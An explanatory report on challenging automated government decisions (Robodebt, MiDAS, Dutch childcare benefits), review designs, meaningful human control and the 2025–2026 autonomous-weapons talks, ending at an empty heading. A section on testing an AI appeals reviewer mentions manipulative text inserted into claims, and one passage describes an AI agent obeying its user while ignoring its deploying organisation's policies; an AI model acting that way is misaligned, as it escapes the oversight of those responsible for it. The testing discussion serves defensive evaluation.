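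The government withdrew the debts and promised to refund what it had collected. It also paid A$112 million under a settlement in 2021. In June 2026 Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Eligible people can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, and the last payments should arrive by July 2028. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

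### MiDAS: notice that came too late

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. When a claimant's reported earnings differed from an employer's records, the system sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and allowed about ten days for a reply. If none came, it could issue a fraud finding automatically. The claimant then owed the benefits, a penalty of four times that amount, and interest. Like Robodebt, MiDAS could also create false discrepancies by spreading an employer's quarterly wage figures evenly over the weeks of the quarter.

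The people accused had 30 days to appeal. Many missed the deadline because they learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

The agency ended fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed its past cases. Of 40,195 findings the system had made alone, 85% were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff involvement may have prevented some mistakes, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases. Either way, 44% is far too high an error rate for accusations of fraud. The state had refunded about $21 million by 2017. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed claimants to sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

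### The Dutch benefits scandal: reviewers bound by the same rule

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims afterwards. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) notes that the tax authority's algorithm treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors, and dates the wrongful repayment demands to 2013–2019.

The algorithm helps explain which parents came under suspicion, but the debts were so large because the authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who could not document a small part of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which over several years could come to tens of thousands of euros. Parents appealed to independent judges, but until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the authority's reading. Lower judges therefore had little room to reduce a demand,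 even if they thought it wildly out of proportion. Prior review would have had the same weakness, because a careful official applying that rule would also have demanded the full amount.

A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The government offered affected parents at least €30,000 each. It first counted about 26,000 of them, but tens of thousands more people have since applied. Compensation has taken years.

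### How organisations respond to challenges

Pi and colleagues examined 43 contested cases, including the Dutch scandal, and found six ways organisations respond: denying responsibility, denying or minimising the harm, restricting who may bring a challenge and where, defending the algorithm, withholding information, and conceding little or conceding late. They coded organisations as defending the algorithm in 20 cases and avoiding scrutiny in 16.

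Withholding information can delay a challenge for years. In 2012 people on Medicaid sued Idaho over a formula that set their care budgets, and the state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest cuts. This worked better than disputing a calculation they could not see. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula and improve appeals. In March 2025 a court held the state department in contempt over delays, and the work was still unfinished in 2026.

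The British government reversed course much faster. In August 2020 the exam regulator's algorithm lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which decide university places, and within days the government returned to teachers' assessments. The harm was immediate, everybody knew who was responsible, and the teachers' grades were already available. Pi and colleagues find this combination in several of the quickest reversals. The old manual checks were also a workable alternative to Robodebt, but returning to them meant giving up the promised savings.

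Organisations abandoned the contested system or practice in 16 of the 43 cases, but affected people received compensation or got back what they had lost in only seven. The collection consists of disputes that reached the press, the courts or regulators, so these success rates are not typical. They do suggest that an organisation can end a system without repairing the harm it did.

Collective action can sometimes do both. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) credits the Robodebt class action with enabling about 394,000 people to recover compensation. The lawyers would be paid only if they won, and the judge doubted that anyone could have brought the case otherwise. He also saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The 2022–23 royal commission, a public inquiry, then released thousands of documents that the claimants'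 lawyers had never seen, and these became the basis for the much larger settlement of 2026. Groups can also seek evidence before anyone brings a claim. Ferrari Zumbini mentions a Spanish Supreme Court ruling of September 2025 that gave the non-profit Civio access to the source code of software that decides who receives a welfare subsidy.

Collective action is slow and expensive. In addition to compensation, the 2026 settlement allows up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administration. A$35 million of the compensation fund goes to the company that financed part of the litigation. A better review system would catch such a fault before people had to bring a class action.

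### Who waits, and who has to prove the case

**Suspending the decision during an appeal** protects people from losing money they may not owe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows recovery. The main drawback for debts is that the agency collects valid ones later. Suspending a refusal of benefits costs more, because the agency has to pay people during the appeal. At the benefits agency with 10,000 denials, 80 of the 280 appellants were correctly denied. Paying each of them $3,000 during the appeal would cost $240,000, some of which the agency would never recover, and the payments would attract more weak appeals.

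A long suspension can also leave people's cases unresolved for years. Australia's benefits agency stopped raising some debts in 2021, and stopped recovering them in 2023, because of doubts about a different calculation method called income apportionment. The courts did not settle the matter until June 2026. Meanwhile, the Ombudsman twice investigated delays in appeals and reviews, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025).

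**Placing the burden of proof on the agency** would have done most to prevent Robodebt. Carney's ruling required the department to get actual salary records instead of leaving recipients to find them. If each check had taken an hour at A$50 an hour, checking all 433,000 people would have cost about A$22 million, little more than 1% of the sum demanded. Even at ten hours a person, the checks would have cost far less than the scheme eventually did. The agency would have to give up some genuine debts for which records no longer exist. The commission's proposal to restore a six-year limit on debt recovery would reduce that problem, since agencies would have to act while employers still had their records.

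### Making a ruling count for everyone

Independent reviewers are necessary, but they did not stop the mass errors in Australia or the Netherlands. Australian tribunal members could reject the rule behind the errors in one case, but the agency could keep applying it in others. Dutch judges had to follow a higher court that had accepted the Dutch rule. Reviewers therefore need permission to question the rule itself, as well as independence from the agency. Independent review also takes time. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports a median of 16 weeks for tribunal cases against the benefits agency and 127 weeks for cases against the immigration department.

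**Published rulings** make it harder for an agency to keep its losses out of public view. Australia replaced its tribunal in October 2024, and the new one must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy. Its president can refer important questions to a senior panel, whose rulings other members must normally consider in similar cases. The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal, believes these powers would have led the old tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. Senior panels are expensive, while publication costs little beyond the work of removing personal details.

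Kyrou may be too confident. He accepts that the department could have avoided a ruling by the panel, and an agency can generally avoid rulings by conceding the cases it expects to lose. A ruling also has little effect if nobody at the agency acts on it. When the Ombudsman examined four Australian agencies, none had a public strategy for learning from tribunal decisions, and staff sometimes treated the decisions as a matter for the legal team alone.

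**Correcting all similar cases** is the most direct remedy for a faulty rule, but doing so after a single ruling is risky. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the government was recalculating debts affected by income apportionment. The department publicly declined to follow the decision, and the claimant appealed. The Department of Social Services (2026) reports that the High Court unanimously accepted the department's reading of the law in June 2026. Had the department applied the tribunal's reading to everyone, it would have repeated a legal mistake in a huge number of cases. Unlike in Robodebt, the department disagreed openly and had already paused recovery, and a court resolved the question.

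A sensible rule would require an agency that loses on a general point either to appeal promptly or to correct every similar case, and to suspend those cases in the meantime. Correction can still be a huge job, since income apportionment involved about 5.5 million debts, and recalculating them at fifteen minutes each would take nearly 1.4 million hours. The government instead offered payments of up to A$600 per affected debt. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government also changed the law in 2025 to validate the old practice retrospectively. Flat payments are quick and cheap to administer, but they undercompensate the people who lost most.

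### Looking for errors that nobody appeals

**Random re-decision** means choosing some unappealed cases by lot and deciding them again. It gives each person chosen a new decision, while an audit may only count errors. The benefits agency has 9,720 unappealed denials, of which 1,800 are wrong. Re-deciding 200 of them at two hours each would take 400 hours and find about 37 errors. That is a lot of work if the agency only corrects those 37, but it is worthwhile if they lead the agency to a fault shared by hundreds of other cases. The reviewers have to gather fresh evidence and be free to question the rule. Reviewers who only repeated Robodebt's averaging would have confirmed every debt.

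**Planting known errors** tests the reviewers. Airport security uses a version of this, in which software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags. A benefits agency could mix 100 invented files with wrong denials into the reviewers' work. If they caught half, the agency could estimate their true catch rate to within about ten percentage points, which it cannot learn from an override rate. It would also need to include denials known to be correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them. At fifteen minutes a file, reviewing 100 invented files would take 25 hours, plus the work of making them convincing. However, reviewers may learn to recognise the fakes, and designers can plant only the kinds of mistake they have thought of, so nobody at the Australian department would have planted a debt that was wrong because of averaging.

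**Sending uncertain cases to people** saves time if the cases the system marks as uncertain are more likely to be wrong. Suppose the benefits agency's software marks 2,000 of its 10,000 denials as uncertain, and these include half of the 2,000 errors. Reviewers who catch half of the errors they see would correct 500 in 500 hours, or one an hour, compared with 0.4 an hour if they read every file. But nobody would review the 1,000 wrong denials that the software did not mark. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong decision when its data are missing a fact, and a system of fixed rules like Robodebt may not measure uncertainty at all. Agencies that use this method should also re-decide a random sample of the unmarked cases.

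### Could an AI system hear the first appeal?

A language model might handle appeals before a person does. It can read a claimant's statement, request missing documents and reply within minutes, which matters to someone waiting for rent money. But it could not replace the human intervention that the GDPR and British law require after most solely automated decisions, and the EU bars online platforms from deciding complaints by automation alone.

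Suppose an AI reviewer hears the benefits agency's 280 appeals. It reverses 80% of the 200 wrong denials and, by mistake, 10% of the 80 correct ones. That leaves 40 people wrongly denied. If half of them continue to a human reviewer who recognises 90% of errors, the two stages correct 178 wrong denials, compared with 180 if people heard every appeal. Staff would need about 14 hours instead of 70, assuming that half of the correctly denied appellants also continue. But if only one in ten of the 40 continues, the total falls to about 164. An extra stage can therefore lead people to give up even when the AI reviewer is fairly accurate, unless the agency automatically passes every refused appeal to a person.

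Before relying on such a system, an agency should show at least the following:

- **It is accurate on appeals.** The agency needs a random sample of appeals in which independent investigators have established the right answer. It should then compare the AI's missed errors and wrong reversals with those of human reviewers who have a realistic amount of time.
- **It does not share the first system's blind spots.** If 600 of the 2,000 wrong denials result from missing earnings records, an AI that reads only the same records will miss all 600, however well it reasons. It has to be able to obtain and weigh new evidence.
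- **It treats the same case alike however the claimant presents it.** The agency can rewrite identical facts in fluent and in broken English, or add text designed to manipulate the model, and check whether the result changes.
- **It refers doubts about the rule to someone who can change it.** Test files should include an unlawful rule that the system has been told to apply.

Robodebt shows why the last test matters. Human tribunal members disagreed about averaging, which was a warning that the department ignored. One AI model hearing all 545 of those appeals would probably have been more consistent. It might have rejected averaging every time, but it might also have accepted it every time, and then there would have been no rulings against the department to discover. An agency could reduce this risk by having people decide a random share of the appeals without seeing the AI's answer.

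If an AI reviewer passed all these tests, the agency would have little reason to wait for people to appeal. It could run the reviewer on all 10,000 denials and reach the 1,800 wrongly denied claimants who never appeal. With the same error rates as on the appeals, the reviewer would correct 1,600 wrong denials and wrongly reverse 800 correct ones. It would then be part of the original decision, and claimants would still need to be able to appeal to a person.

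## Meaningful human control as a general concept

Appeals and random re-decisions help only if someone can still correct the decision. A car can hit a pedestrian, or a weapon can destroy a target, before anyone can object. In such cases, people have to exercise control before the system runs or while it is running. Meaningful human control means that people have enough influence over a system for its actions to reflect human reasons and for someone to be accountable for those actions.

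### Where the phrase came from

In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence published a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. It described letting an aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without human approval, as "only a small technical step", and considered this legal if the system could properly apply the laws of war. Yet in 2013 a minister told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British organisation that works on legal limits to weapons, called on the government to explain what such control involved. It proposed "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements:

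- **Information:** the operator and planners know enough about the target area, the reason the system suggested a target, and the likely effects.
- **Action:** a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

Article 36 did not think setting a mission's parameters in advance was enough, since somebody would do that even for a fully autonomous weapon. Its later briefing added that control must be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt (Article 36, 2015). Researchers have since applied the idea to cars, hiring and social media moderation.

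### The responsibility gap

Meaningful human control is meant to prevent a problem that *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) identified in machines that learn. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

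A machine that changes its own rules as it works does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from video which ground is easy to cross and then drives into a hole. The operator never told it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound learning method, but the vehicle's decision was based on experience it had gathered on Mars.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the same problem to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines one that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, with no malfunction and no mistaken order. His argument has five steps:

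1. In a just war, someone must be fairly answerable for the deaths.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they could not control.
3. Neither the designers nor the commander control what a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses to do.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.
5. Nobody is therefore fairly answerable for the deaths it causes, and using it is wrong.

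The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for knowingly taking a risk, as an officer is when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, but not for ones that really choose their own targets. He compares those to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commander does not control them but too young to be responsible themselves. The comparison gives his argument little support, because most people would hold a commander who sent children into battle responsible for what the children did.

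Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. That would give victims someone to hold responsible, and volunteering makes the arrangement fairer, but it does not give the volunteer control. Institutions can also take responsibility by paying compensation and changing their practices. The Australian government refunded Robodebt debts without needing to establish first which officials were to blame. This provides a remedy, though it would not satisfy someone who thinks a particular person must answer for a death.

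The third step of Sparrow's argument is the weakest when applied to most automated decisions. Much benefits software follows fixed rules, so its designers can predict what it will do. Even with a learning system, an agency that knows it will get one claim in twenty wrong is answerable for accepting that error rate, although nobody could say which claims will be affected. Matthias objects that a statistic does not guarantee against errors, but people are often responsible for risks they chose to take. A real responsibility gap is more likely when nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm, or when the people who understood the risk did not make the decision to take it.

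### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the best-known account of what control requires. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

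**Tracking** requires the system to be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however much software or machinery stands between the people and the effects. The system must also respond to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if the facts or the reasons were different. High accuracy does not prove that a system meets this condition. One image classifier successfully told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

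**Tracing.** At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must

- understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally, for instance with blame, because of those effects and their own role.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both parts, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

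The responsible person does not have to be present at the critical moment. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when the crash happens, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore partly agree with Roorda, who argued that commanders keep control of autonomous weapons by following NATO's existing targeting procedures. But they object that a procedure can make commanders responsible without enabling them to judge, for example, whether the enemy could tamper with the software or whether staff could switch the weapon off in time.

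### Four properties to design for

Engineers cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four more practical properties:

1. The system has an explicit domain, covering both what it *can* do and what it *ought* to do, and stays inside it. A benefits agency might let software check earnings but not judge whether someone had good cause to leave a job.
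2. People and the system have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. If a driver and an automated car each treat the other as being in charge, nobody is driving.
3. People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires. In short, responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.
4. Links connect the system's actions to human decisions in both directions. People know they are responsible when they make a decision, and investigators can later find the decisions that led to an outcome.

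The third property rules out blaming a manager who has the final say over hiring but no real part in assessing the candidates. The fourth requires organisations to record who decided what, which goes further than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge.

### Three people who might be in control

Being in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

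Suppose a bank operator must approve each alert before the system freezes an account, and she approves them all without reading them. She is in the loop, but she contributes nothing to tracking because the result would be the same whatever the file contained. The system's decisions might still track good reasons, but only because its designers gave it good rules. If she has training and fifteen minutes for each alert, she can understand what she approves and is responsible for not reading it. If she has only ten seconds, much more of the responsibility belongs to the manager who set the pace.

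Suppose an official lets software pay benefit claims automatically when the employer's records match the claimant's statement and the payment is under $500, and leaves all other claims to staff. She has tested the rule and accepts responsibility for it, but she never sees an individual payment. The system can meet both conditions even though she is not in the loop. Her control lasts only while the limits suit the circumstances, so someone has to notice if employers start reporting wages a month late. Article 36 would not accept this arrangement for a weapon if each attack needs fresh consideration of the target and context. The stricter standard for weapons is reasonable because nobody can undo an attack, while the agency can usually recover a wrong payment.

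The third person supervises an automated car. He watches the road, knows the car's weaknesses and accepts that people will blame him for a crash. But the car alerts him only half a second before a collision, and at 39 mph it travels almost nine metres in that time. He appears to meet both parts of the tracing condition as written, which suggests that the wording is too weak. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing requires people capable of taking active steps to prevent harm, and he cannot take them in time. The rule that responsibility should not exceed ability leads more directly to the right answer, which is that the car is not under his control. The car may still be under its designers' control if its own braking responds properly to people in the road.

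### The moral crumple zone

People often blame the supervisor or nearest operator of an automated system for failures they had limited control over, while the technology appears faultless. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died.

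American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes, but Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Pilots who mostly monitor an autopilot also get little practice at flying. The rules for certifying autopilots treated the software as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilot was the only part of the system that could officially fail.

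The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is a less clear example. It detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not classify her correctly or predict that she would enter its path. Uber had deactivated the automatic emergency braking and relied on a backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB, the American transport safety board, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's distraction by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and failure to address their complacency. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), Vasquez received three years' supervised probation, and prosecutors declined to charge Uber.

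Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because a driver watching the road might have had time to react. But Uber had more control over the risk than she did, because it decided to do without the braking system and to put only one person in the car, yet only she faced criminal punishment.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Elish points out that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Good records and time to investigate therefore help to prevent moral crumple zones. Merely naming a responsible person can create a moral crumple zone, and "blank check" responsibility carries the same risk unless the person who accepts it can refuse to use the system.

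### Vagueness, demands and outcomes

Critics often call the concept vague. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that people use the phrase without saying whether they mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. States' definitions for weapons and clinical definitions in medicine have to settle such questions for their own fields.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons are relevant. An AI agent might do exactly what its user wants while ignoring the policies of the organisation that deployed it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes this kind of failure, in which a system tracks nearby reasons perfectly but not more distant ones.

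Researchers also disagree about which reasons a system must respond to for it to be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knowingly attacks with a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* discusses another view, on which the system must respond to reasons that people *ought* to act on, so this attack would not be under meaningful human control. The first view seems better because it separates the question of who is responsible for the attack from whether the attack was right.

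Meaningful human control can still be studied. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) assesses it in partially automated driving by combining measurements of behaviour with questionnaires and drivers' comments. The behavioural measurements matter because drivers can feel in control of a car that would not respond to them in an emergency.

The concept may also be too demanding. People often use automation because no expert is available or because the work is too fast for a person, and in a large organisation nobody may understand both the software and its effects. But the tracing condition requires someone to understand what the system can do, not every calculation it makes. Tests and a list of known weaknesses can provide much of that understanding. If they are not enough, the organisation can limit the system to easier tasks. Santoni de Sio and van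 den Hoven, for example, suggest separate lanes for automated vehicles that cannot deal safely with cyclists. When little is at stake, the effort may not be worthwhile. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, a harm too small to justify appointing someone to answer for every journey.

The most serious difficulty is that a system under human control can still produce bad outcomes. Robodebt's software applied the averaging rule that officials had chosen, and the results were terrible. A system can also do well without much control. Suppose the benefits agency's staff thoroughly understand the software behind its 2,000 wrong denials. A new model would make only 1,000, but nobody could predict where it would fail. Keeping the old software would make it easier for the agency to explain its decisions and to foresee when a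 change in the law would make them wrong, but another 1,000 people would wrongly be denied benefits. With frequent audits and easy appeals, the new model is probably the better choice. The case for control is much stronger when a single error can kill someone, because an appeal cannot undo the harm.

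## Meaningful human control over weapons

Someone killed in a strike cannot appeal, and armed forces rarely tell people they are targets. A human therefore has to review an attack before the weapon hits. An investigation afterwards can hold someone responsible or prevent further mistakes, but it cannot reverse a death.

### Legal duties before and during an attack

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review resembles an audit because it concerns the weapon in general and not a particular attack. However, the state that wants the weapon carries out the review itself and need not publish the result. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though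 the US reviews new weapons under its own rules.

A single review works less well for software that later changes. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. The group's December draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), called for a new review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon chooses targets. France listed reviews of modified systems among the points missing from the report the group adopted in September 2026, according to a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The US said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how to conduct these reviews.

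For each attack, international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, imposes three main duties:

- **Distinction:** attackers may target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives.
- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
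- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

A sensor can help with distinction by telling a tank from a tractor. Proportionality is harder to automate because it requires weighing civilian lives against a military advantage that depends on the commander's plan. A commander can make that judgement before launch, but it holds only while the situation stays roughly as expected. Little is likely to change in an empty field during a ten-minute search, but over ten hours a bus may arrive or the enemy may surrender. Limits on time and area therefore provide much of the protection that a reviewer would provide in a benefits case.

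These duties fall on people whatever the weapon does. The United States told the experts in *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) that machines "are not intervening moral agents", so nobody escapes responsibility for a decision by using an autonomous weapon. The legal principle is sound, but someone still has to find out after a strike who knew what. The December 2025 draft would have required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations. The armed forces would still be investigating themselves, usually with evidence that the victims' families cannot see.

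### Which weapons count as autonomous

The current version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023 (Sari, 2026), sets out US policy. It covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025). The Geneva draft uses a similar definition but also requires that the system be able to *identify* a target.

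States argued about that extra word for years. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three functions in the definition, partly to keep guided missiles out of it. Most other states thought that selecting a target already involves identifying it, and that the extra word might exclude too much. States also disagreed about "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia and the US insisted on keeping. The December draft kept the word but specified that a weapon is not excluded merely because someone can use it without killing anyone.

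On the last day of the talks, the chair read out the group's understanding of its definition, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A system still counts as autonomous if people give it only a category of targets and it determines which objects to attack. The chair distinguished such a category from a specific group that the attack's planners have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. A drone that searches a valley for any tank would therefore count, while a missile sent at a tank column that a commander has already identified apparently would not. The US had made much the same distinction in *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), between using autonomy to hit a target that the operator expressly intended and letting the weapon find a target.

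The definition excludes software that only recommends targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* distinguishes autonomous weapons from such decision-support tools by the weapons' capacity to select a target without human intervention. The definition therefore excludes the best-known recent cases of AI in war, in which people approved the software's recommendations.

### What the competing standards require

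Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, tried to make the phrase usable by starting from how people already use weapons. They listed three essential components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
3. Designers have built and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

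Nothing in the list requires a person to watch the weapon until it hits. Horowitz and Scharre warned against a standard so strict that it would rule out weapons that armed forces have long used lawfully, since soldiers have rarely had perfect information about their targets. The warning is reasonable, but it makes the benchmark past practice, which did not include weapons that could search for targets for hours.

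The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL, goes further. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that they could be used in law enforcement, and that states and armed groups may acquire or misuse them. Against objects, it would allow only targets that are military *by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target by carrying troops may lose that status before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's general position, published in 2021, adds limits on duration, area and scale, and a ban on weapons whose effects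 users cannot sufficiently predict.

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not rule out any category of target. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against incoming weapons.

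Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with IHL, but argues that each state should choose the form of that control and that no new restrictions are needed. The table compares these positions with the December 2025 draft, which covers practical limits more fully than the other Geneva texts.

| | ICRC | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva draft, December 2025 | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
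| **Target types** | No people; only objects that are military by nature | No category excluded | Military objects | No limit beyond existing law |
| **Duration and area** | Limits on both, and on scale | Must match the commander's intentions; otherwise the weapon stops or asks for input | Limits on both, and on the number of engagements | Left to each state |
| **Predictability** | Ban on weapons with unpredictable effects | Realistic testing, including against enemy countermeasures | Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Left to each state |
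| **Power to intervene** | Supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both | Left to each state |

Small differences in wording matter. Under the Geneva draft, a weapon that destroys itself after an hour could satisfy the clause on intervention even if nobody could stop it during that hour. The draft also prohibited unpredictable effects, but listed limits on targets, time and area only as measures that states "should" take. The American limit on duration depends on the commander's intentions, so a commander who intends a week-long search of a large region does not break it.

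Judgement and control are different safeguards. A commander can exercise judgement before launching a weapon that nobody can recall, and an operator with an emergency stop has some control but may not know what the weapon is about to hit. The Geneva draft asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and Bruun and colleagues found that most states liked having both words. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that international humanitarian law already implicitly requires both, while the US considers them useful guidance for obeying the law. If the law does require them, using a weapon without such control is unlawful even if it hits only enemy soldiers, much as Article 22 of the GDPR can forbid a correct automated decision. Under the US view, whether the use is lawful depends only on the attack itself.

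States that want a treaty mostly favour the stricter reading. In 2023 a group including Argentina, the Philippines and Panama proposed a protocol based on "meaningful human control". More recently, treaty supporters have been willing to negotiate from the Geneva drafts, which suggests they would accept the limits in the fourth column as a starting point. The drafts' supporters still want more. Article 36 (2025) praised an early version for its limits on targets, duration, area and scale but wanted the rules refined and clarified.

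### The 2026 talks

By July 2026 the draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In the final week, Russia, the US and others insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the adopted report omits all four requirements, along with ethical considerations and references to design and development. It covers only international humanitarian law rather than all international law. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. France would have liked to keep limits on how far a weapon can change its own mission parameters.

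The report affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement, and every state in the group accepted it, though not for the same reasons. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye declared that these words set no new legal standard and do not demand constant, direct control of a weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the question of whether this is consensus without agreement, and the states probably do not agree on what control means.

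Support for negotiations was broad. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that on 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to move to negotiations, with nine abstentions. The five votes against came from the US, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

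The CCW takes decisions by consensus, however, so a few states can block what the others want. At its review conference in November, a bloc of seven countries including Austria, Brazil and Mexico led the push for a binding protocol. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The legal news service Jurist reported that the conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have a mandate to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it is binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty.

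Leaving legal force undecided could help the drafting, because states may accept strict limits that might never bind them. It also gives them a reason to oppose a binding text later. The two years may therefore produce a more precise definition of human control without obliging anyone to exercise it. The agreed text still does not include a ban on targeting people, which is the ICRC's main demand. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, argued for the ban again on 3 December.

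### Patriot: a minute to decide

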